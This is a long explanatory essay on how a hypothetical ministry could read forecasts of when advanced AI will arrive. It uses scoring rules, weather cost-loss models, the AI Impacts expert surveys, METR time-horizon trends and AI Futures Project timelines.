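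An organisation that ranks forecasters by Brier score could therefore hire the wrong ones for its purposes. The meteorologists Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, warn of a cruder version of the problem. If officials judge a service by the share of events it detects, the service can improve its figure by predicting the event more often. Suppose the ministry's first team did this, raising its hit rate from 70 to 80 percent and its false alarm rate from 20 to 30 percent. It would detect more arrivals, but the value of its report would fall from 4 to 3.5.

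### When one source is better for everyone

The statistician David Blackwell (1953) showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their options and losses, exactly when someone with only the first source could reproduce the second by adding random noise. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) applies the same test to calibrated forecasts. One forecast dominates another if someone could simulate the second from the first alone.

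The ministry's first team passes this test against the cheaper one. If we replace each of its reports with a random one that is "early" 56 percent of the time after a real "early" and 36 percent of the time after a real "late", the new reports are "early" in 50 percent of cases where AI arrives and 40 percent where it doesn't. These are the same rates as the cheaper team's. Scrambling can't make the reports more useful, because any ministry that wanted scrambled reports could scramble the originals itself. At equal prices, every ministry should choose the first team or be indifferent.

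Ana and Ben can't be ranked in this way. If Ben's forecasts could be made by scrambling Ana's, they would never be worth more than hers to anyone, but they are worth more to the ministry. Nor could Ana's be made by scrambling Ben's, because hers are worth more to the ministry with the 10 percent threshold. Most pairs of real forecasters probably can't be ranked either, because one would have to be at least as informative as the other at every threshold, and people who use different evidence tend to be good at recognising different things. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) notes that Blackwell's ordering fails to rank even very simple sources, and that later economists got more decisive rankings only by restricting the kinds of decision they considered.

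Feng and colleagues propose a way to compare forecasters when Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. Their "informativeness gap" is the largest advantage that one forecaster can have over another in any decision, with the stakes held to a common scale. By their formula, Ana's largest possible advantage over Ben is about three times his largest over her. A company selling forecasts to clients it knows nothing about might therefore reasonably pick Ana. The ministry should still pick Ben, because he is more useful for the particular decision it has to make.

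### How weather forecasters measure usefulness

Weather forecasters can put these ideas to work because their users face the same kind of choice every day. The cost-loss model, already familiar from the farmer and the frost, goes back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses it to define the relative value of a forecast:

relative value = saving from the forecast ÷ saving from a perfect forecast

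Both savings are relative to the best choice a user could make from the base rate alone. The ministry's first team saves 4 and perfect information would save 10, so the team's relative value is 40 percent.

Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, applied this to five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain or snow in a day. The forecasts covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users up to 40 percent of the value of a perfect one if protection cost them about 0.3 times the loss it would prevent. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from the same forecasts, because they would have done at least as well by always protecting themselves or never doing so.

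The Centre also produced probabilities by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counting how often rain appeared. These "ensemble" forecasts were more valuable to every user and helped a much wider range of them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a study of machine-learned forecasts, finds a similar difference one day ahead, with a single forecast useful for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56 and an ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

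Part of the reason is that someone who issues a yes-or-no forecast has to decide how probable an event must be before saying "yes", and that threshold suits some users better than others. If the forecast is a probability, each user can apply her own threshold. The same problem arises when officials ask advisers whether advanced AI will arrive by a certain date. An adviser who thinks the probability is 40 percent may well answer "no", and the officials would then wait when they ought to prepare.

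Richardson's results for heavier rain show that a general score can mislead. More than 20 millimetres fell in a day in only about 2 percent of cases. The Brier skill score, which is 0 for always forecasting the base rate and 1 for perfect forecasts, was 0.06. Yet users with low cost-loss ratios could get roughly 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts. Richardson explains that the skill score equals the overall value to users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and few users with high ratios had anything to gain.

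Real users don't seem to be spread evenly across the possible ratios of a precaution's cost to the loss it prevents. Studies put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If most precautions against AI are similarly cheap compared with the damage they prevent, the most useful forecasters will be those who can tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent one, a skill that improves a Brier score only slightly.

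These weather results are calculations of what users would save if they followed the cost-loss rule, not observed savings. Doswell and Brooks doubt that theory can settle how valuable forecasts are, and call for studies of what particular users spend and lose. They cite one by Leigh (1995), who worked with an airline on its decisions about whether to carry extra fuel in case bad weather diverted a flight.

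The model also measures a forecast's value only by average losses. Stephenson simulated a user who faces 30 chances of a damaging event, each with a probability of one in 30, and whose protection costs a tenth of the loss. Minimizing the average loss required a false alarm rate of about 8 percent, while minimizing unusually large total losses required about 23 percent. A ministry that fears disaster more than waste might therefore prefer a forecaster who raises the alarm more readily, even though her forecasts would be worth less by the calculations above.

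### When recalibration helps

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, relabelling can correct them. If events happen half the time when she says 30 percent, a user can read her "30" as "50". Richardson recommends relabelling so that users can take the numbers at face value. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) notes that decision makers usually take forecasts at face value anyway, because they don't know the true frequencies.

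In a choice between two options, relabelling helps only if it moves a stated probability across the threshold. Suppose the first team gives probabilities instead of words. It says 11 percent when it would have reported "late", which is accurate. It says 30 percent when it would have reported "early", but AI arrives in 54 percent of those cases. A ministry that trusts these figures always waits, so it gains nothing from information that is worth 4. Treating 30 percent as 54 percent recovers all of that value. If the team had said 45 percent instead of 30, the correction would improve its Brier score but not change the ministry's decision.

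An exaggerated forecast can be worse than none. If the cheaper team says 40 percent when the right figure is 29, the ministry will prepare, and its expected loss will be 1 higher than without the forecast. Correcting the stated probability removes that harm, but it can't make the report worth more than zero, because it doesn't help the team tell early arrivals from late ones. Doswell and Brooks describe the opposite extreme, a weather service that is always wrong, where a sensible user would do very well by preparing for the reverse of whatever it predicted.

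Calibration matters more when the choice is about how much to stake. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares a forecaster who says only 0 or 100 percent, and is nearly always right, with a calibrated one who says 67 percent in three quarters of cases and 0 percent in the rest. The first has the better Brier score and is more useful to a gambler who cares only about average winnings. But anyone who believes a forecast of 100 percent will bet everything and be ruined the first time it is wrong. A cautious gambler does better with the calibrated forecaster, because she will hold some money back when the forecast is 67 percent.

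Relabelling also requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, so that the user can learn what correction to make. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that users may gain less than past performance suggests if conditions change or if they chose their threshold from too few cases. To correct an adviser's probabilities for AI's arrival, the ministry would have to check how her probabilities turned out on other questions, such as when AI systems would pass particular tests, and assume that she makes the same kind of error about arrival.

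The ministry can at least work out how large an error would change its choice. If an adviser says 10 percent, the correct probability would have to be more than three times as high to change it. If an adviser says 30 percent, an underestimate of four percentage points would be enough.

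## Reading an expert survey of arrival times

When an adviser gives the ministry a probability of arrival, it often comes from a survey of AI researchers, usually through a single quoted year. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The ministry needs a probability that fits its own definition and five-year deadline, and to get one from a quoted year, it has to know how the survey team derived that year.

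### From questionnaires to a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from the autumn of 2023. The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part. That is a normal rate for a survey of this size, but the people who answered may have had different views from those who didn't. The make-up of the sample can matter a good deal, since respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest.

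*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* randomly split respondents into two groups. In what the survey calls the fixed-probabilities framing, one group estimated the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI had arrived. In the fixed-years framing, the other group estimated the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The team fitted a smooth curve, from a standard family called the gamma distribution, through each person's three points to estimate that person's probability of arrival by every future year. It then averaged these probabilities across respondents for each year. Newspapers quote the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would give.

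Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging involve judgement. Fitting matters to the ministry because nobody in the fixed-years group answered a question about anything nearer than ten years, so their contribution to a five-year probability comes entirely from the shape of the curve the team chose.

The method of combining the curves can also change a decision. Suppose 40 percent of respondents are certain AI will arrive within five years and the other 60 percent are certain it won't. The averaged curve gives a probability of 40 percent, above the ministry's action threshold of one third, but the median respondent's probability is zero. If the ministry thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, it should use the average and prepare.

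### Two definitions, decades apart

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. One was high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was full automation of labour, which exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, they told respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

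The two dates have been more than half a century apart in every survey, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
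| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Not every respondent answered both questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. People answering the question about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those answering the question about occupations were not. The occupations group had also just considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. The word "occupation" may have made some people think of physical work they would otherwise have overlooked. Some may also have assumed, despite the instructions, that automation means adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same assumption when they describe full automation of labour as requiring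 economic deployment. An official who followed them would treat 2116 as a forecast of social effect, although the question was about capability.

Other answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents to the December 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. Yet they didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This suggests that people don't estimate the date for all tasks by considering the individual tasks, although the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated them all.

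A looser definition brings the date much closer. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent said such AI already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. The sample is small, but even with a larger one the ministry couldn't use the total of 66 percent as a probability. It is the share of researchers who chose those answers, and someone who thinks arrival within five years is 51 percent likely counts the same as someone who is sure of it.

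### How much the wording matters

Even when the definition stays the same, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it an even chance within 34. Earlier surveys found a difference in the same direction. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The resulting date of 2047 is a compromise between very different answers from two groups of similar people.

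For comparison, the combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the largest change in the series. The change is probably real, because both surveys combined the same two framings and even the 2023 group with the later forecast gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 figure. Its size is harder to interpret. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected most of those tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, the expected wait fell by about a third in the broad forecast and by much less in the forecasts for particular tasks.

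Wording doesn't change every answer this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's questions about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes by arguing that four versions produced similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth. However, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 17-year gap shows that wording affects their answers too.

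### A survey that appeared 21 months late

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports AI Impacts' fourth survey, which collected answers in December 2024. The fullest news account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 percent), and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. It drew its sample from researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The paper acknowledges that this probably leaves out many researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues. Those researchers have seen the newest systems, though they also have a financial interest in optimism.

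A "within five years" forecast made in December 2024 covers the period to December 2029, and more than a third of that period had passed when the results came out. A ministry planning for the five years from the end of 2026 needs to read the curve at December 2031, seven years after the survey.

The larger problem is that respondents hadn't seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. The median moved 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey and another five in roughly the same time after it, and opinion could easily have moved as far again by September 2026. So the median of 2042 is better evidence of what researchers thought at the end of 2024 than of what they think now. The delay matters less for comparisons between the four surveys, or for the finding that the two definitions produce dates decades apart.

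Some modellers revise their dates within days of new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than stop using it. In November 2026, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved the likely date to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did so after METR, a group that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

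### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids long delays by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and of members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

Readers can still misread a prompt answer, especially if a date comes with a condition. Suppose, as an illustration, that a panel's median date for advanced AI is 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100, and that the panel's median probability of arrival before 2100 is 80 percent. The probability of arrival by 2050 is then roughly

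0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent

The result is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A reader who took 2050 as an ordinary median would overstate the probability of arrival by that year by 10 points. The overall curve reaches 50 percent only when the conditional curve reaches 62.5 percent, some time after 2050.

A summary that drops part of the question can mislead in the same way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats an early version of one of the institute's results, in which the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give that answer while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute restored the original wording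 after readers complained, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

The panel answers monthly, so an official should check for its latest answers before relying on older ones. Nothing published before November 2026 can reflect METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

### How experts have done so far

Nobody has scored an expert survey on its arrival forecasts, because the event hasn't happened under strict definitions and people disagree about whether it has under looser ones. The available evidence of experts' accuracy comes from shorter-range questions, on which they have mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

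In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Todd, who sits on the panel, puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53 percent. The set of problems changes over time, which may explain the difference between GPT-5.2's score and Todd's figure.

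Todd reviewed other forecasts in October 2026. Most panelists expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, and it passed 100 billion by July. OpenAI says that its AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If the proof is correct, the date forecast by the researchers who answered in December 2024 was 28 years too late.

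Todd judges that experts did better than superforecasters and the public, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Experts have underestimated how soon AI would pass particular tests, but there is no sign that they underestimated how soon it would change the economy.

Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests caution about correcting for this by moving every arrival date closer. He was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so he forecast a pace between that and the earlier, slower one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20. The first mistake could well affect a forecast of arrival too, but the second is specific to test scores. He was also reviewing forecasts that had already been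 settled, and questions on which progress is quick tend to be settled first. The record supports some upward correction to short-range probabilities of capability, but does not show how large it should be.

Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentions 2012 research that found experts were no better than the public at predicting AI over the long term. That research predates all four AI Impacts surveys. According to Todd, experts have recently been more accurate than the public, at least over a year or two.

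### What a survey is still good for

The respondents are specialists in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues do not claim that they forecast well. Their answers differ so widely that most must be far from the truth. The argument for asking them is that few people know the technology better and that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works only if the errors are unrelated, but researchers who read the same papers and watch the same systems may all be wrong in the same direction, as they seem to have been about mathematics.

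A survey, unlike a single model, also shows how much informed people disagree. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the panel, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. Forethought points out that the averaged curves in the AI Impacts surveys have 80 percent intervals that stretch from years to centuries. The large sample makes the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement.

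An average of 1,580 people's answers is also hard for any one group of modellers to move far in either direction. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, moved its dates after a single METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic had removed the most important evidence before publication, calling it proprietary, so outsiders cannot check most of what the estimate rests on. One sceptic quoted in the article complained that the report "is missing too much". The modellers may turn out to be right, in which case the survey will have been slow to reflect the change. The people who write a survey's questions can affect its result far more than any one modeller can, as the difference between the two framings shows.

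### From the survey to the ministry's probability

Suppose the ministry chooses at the end of 2026, so its five years run to the end of 2031. The following calculation is illustrative but uses the published results.

The ministry first has to match a survey question to its own definition. It wants to know when the first AI system will exist that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Of the two survey questions, the one about high-level machine intelligence is closer, because respondents were less likely to confuse it with adoption. But that question covers every task, so it is stricter than the ministry's definition, and the probability the ministry needs is higher than the survey's figure.

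Next, the ministry should read the curve at its own deadline, 2031. In the 2023 survey, the curve reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 18 percent in 2031. From the median alone, the ministry could have concluded only that the figure is below 50 percent.

The answers assumed no major disruption to science. If the ministry gives disruption a 10 percent chance, and thinks AI would not arrive by 2031 in that case, the probability of arrival by then falls from 18 percent to about 16 percent (0.9 × 18). A date conditional on arrival before 2100, like the one in the earlier illustration, needs the same kind of correction.

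Finally, the ministry can test whether framing alone would change its choice. These are the results if each group's curve has the same shape as the combined one, but is rescaled in time to reach 50 percent after 34 or 17 years instead of 24.

| Answers used (illustrative) | Probability of arrival by the end of 2031 | Best choice with a threshold of one third | Best choice with a threshold of 20 percent |
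|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, both groups | 16 percent | Wait | Wait |
| Every task, fixed-years group | 12 percent | Wait | Wait |
| Every task, fixed-probabilities group | 22 percent | Wait | Prepare |
| Every occupation | below 10 percent | Wait | Wait |

With its threshold of one third, the ministry would wait whichever group's answers it used. If preparing cost 12 instead of 20, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the choice would depend on which form of the question respondents happened to get. In that case, the ministry shouldn't base its decision on the survey alone.

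If we use the fourth survey's median of 2042 and assume the same shape and framing effect, the combined figure rises to 19 percent and the range becomes 14 to 26 percent. These figures don't yet account for the looser definition or for developments since December 2024. Both push the probability up, and together they would have to add about 15 points to the combined figure before the ministry should prepare.

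## Reading a trend extrapolation and combining it with a survey

The ministry's survey figure of 19 percent comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024. A trend extrapolation can include AI systems released since then. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the group whose report on Anthropic moved the AI Futures Project's dates in November 2026. METR tracks how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it.

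### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of tasks it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The model itself may finish in minutes, so the horizon is not the time an AI agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out a certain kind of file from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded, but had to estimate the times for 21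 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log of the model's horizon − log of the task's length))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. A model therefore has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon. β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

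Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the line's slope more than the horizon of any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together.

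### Extending the line

In spring 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The time until models reach some longer horizon is

doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

A work-month of 167 hours is about 10 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or 7 doublings away. The table counts from April 2026 and uses three doubling times. Seven months is the original trend. Four months is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the current pace in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The third, 89 days, comes from METR's January 2026 revision, which fitted a line to models released since 2024.

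| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months, February 2027 | 20 months, December 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months, June 2027 | 28 months, August 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months, April 2028 | 49 months, May 2030 |

Whether this spread matters depends on a policy's lead time. If the ministry starts work at the end of 2026 and wants to finish before models reach the work-year, it has 12, 20 or 41 months, depending on the doubling time. The spread doesn't matter for a measure that takes six months, which would be ready in all three cases, or for one that takes four years, which would be late in all three. But the two-year security programme from the earlier example would be ready only if the doubling time is seven months, so a ministry considering it has reason to care which doubling time is right.

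### Which years to fit

Recent progress has been faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

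The fastest line isn't necessarily the best guide to the next five years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising so fast. The main counterargument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

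Published uncertainty bands rarely cover this choice. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits one line starting in 2019 and another starting in 2023, extends both to a work-month and a work-year, and gets its bands by resampling the models 10,000 times. Such bands show how much the dates depend on which models are in the sample, but they don't include METR's uncertainty about its tasks or the chance that the trend will change.

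The newest points on the chart are the least certain. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails at a good number of tasks, and the best models now fail at few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a work-month. Lee concludes that the acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models above that level out of its fits.

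Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress up to 30 minutes is weak evidence that progress will stay rapid beyond it.

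METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

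### From METR's tasks to real work

A model that succeeds half the time is not ready to replace anyone. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, though they doubled about as quickly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. If it halved with every additional 16 hours, a model's horizon would be 16 hours at 50 percent reliability, about 5 hours at 80 percent and only 14 minutes at 99 percent. An attacker who can keep trying may need no more than 50 percent, but the ministry's definition, work at or above human level, implies a much stricter standard.

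METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a computer can score all of them and few involve scarce resources or other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human sample was small and biased, and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar rate. In another test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that METR rates at 16 hours might therefore take someone already familiar with the work one to three hours.

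A constant error only delays the forecast dates. If METR's horizons are all ten times too long, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a doubling time of four months. An error that grows over time is more serious, and Naam claims to have found one in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that AI completes 80 percent of real tasks only up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

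OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also gives some support to the trend. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If the tasks are comparable, the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least matching METR's original pace. But researchers choose what to hand over to agents, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model to 25 percent for writing the code that runs it for users.

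The date at which models reach a work-year depends heavily on the starting point. The first two rows below use METR's tasks, on which Mythos Preview reaches 4 hours at 80 percent reliability. The third starts from Naam's estimate for OpenAI in October 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50 percent reliability | 7.0 | December 2027 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
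| 4 hours, 80 percent reliability | 9.0 | June 2028 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 16 minutes, 80 percent reliability, real tasks | 12.9 | late 2029 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

On METR's tasks, even the slowest trend reaches a work-year by the ministry's deadline, the end of 2031, so a more exact doubling time would add little to the five-year forecast. Precision matters more on Naam's figures, where a trend with a seven-month doubling time reaches a work-year more than two years after the deadline. The third row is the strictest if OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know the code well, because they get more done in a year than a contractor does.

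### How the AI Futures Project gets to a date

METR's chart doesn't show which time horizon would count as "advanced AI". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes the many readers who took the original paper as confirmation that AGI was five years away, although it said little about AGI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Somebody has to judge what length of software task would correspond to the ability to do most economically valuable work.

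The AI Futures Project makes such judgements explicit. Its forecasters define a milestone and decide what horizon a system would need to reach it. They then estimate how quickly horizons are doubling and how much that pace will change as AI does more of the research. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Later milestones are the superhuman AI researcher described in the previous section and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work.

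The *AI 2027* project's dates have moved both later and earlier. The original scenario had AI taking over its own development in 2027. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, and gave May 2031 as a representative date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028.

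Part of that change came from new data, which led him to cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his impression of Opus 4.6. If the doubling time stays at four months, this second revision accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half.

The November revision relied most on METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up due to AI five months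 ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Even the lowest of those figures is above the ministry's threshold of one third, with four years of its five-year period to come. But there are good reasons not to adopt these numbers as they stand. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when budgets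 grow more slowly. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks shorter dates are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### The dispute over the curve

An earlier argument about the project's model shows how much a forecast can depend on the shape of a curve. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast behind *AI 2027*. He mainly criticized its use of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

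Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. The doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Over the first few doublings, this curve is hard to tell apart from a steady trend with noisy data.

titotal objected that the team had no empirical support for such a curve and had chosen its form arbitrarily. He also criticised it for using personal judgement in place of a fitted curve to predict when AI would reach the top score on one benchmark, and for publishing a graph that didn't represent the model's typical results.

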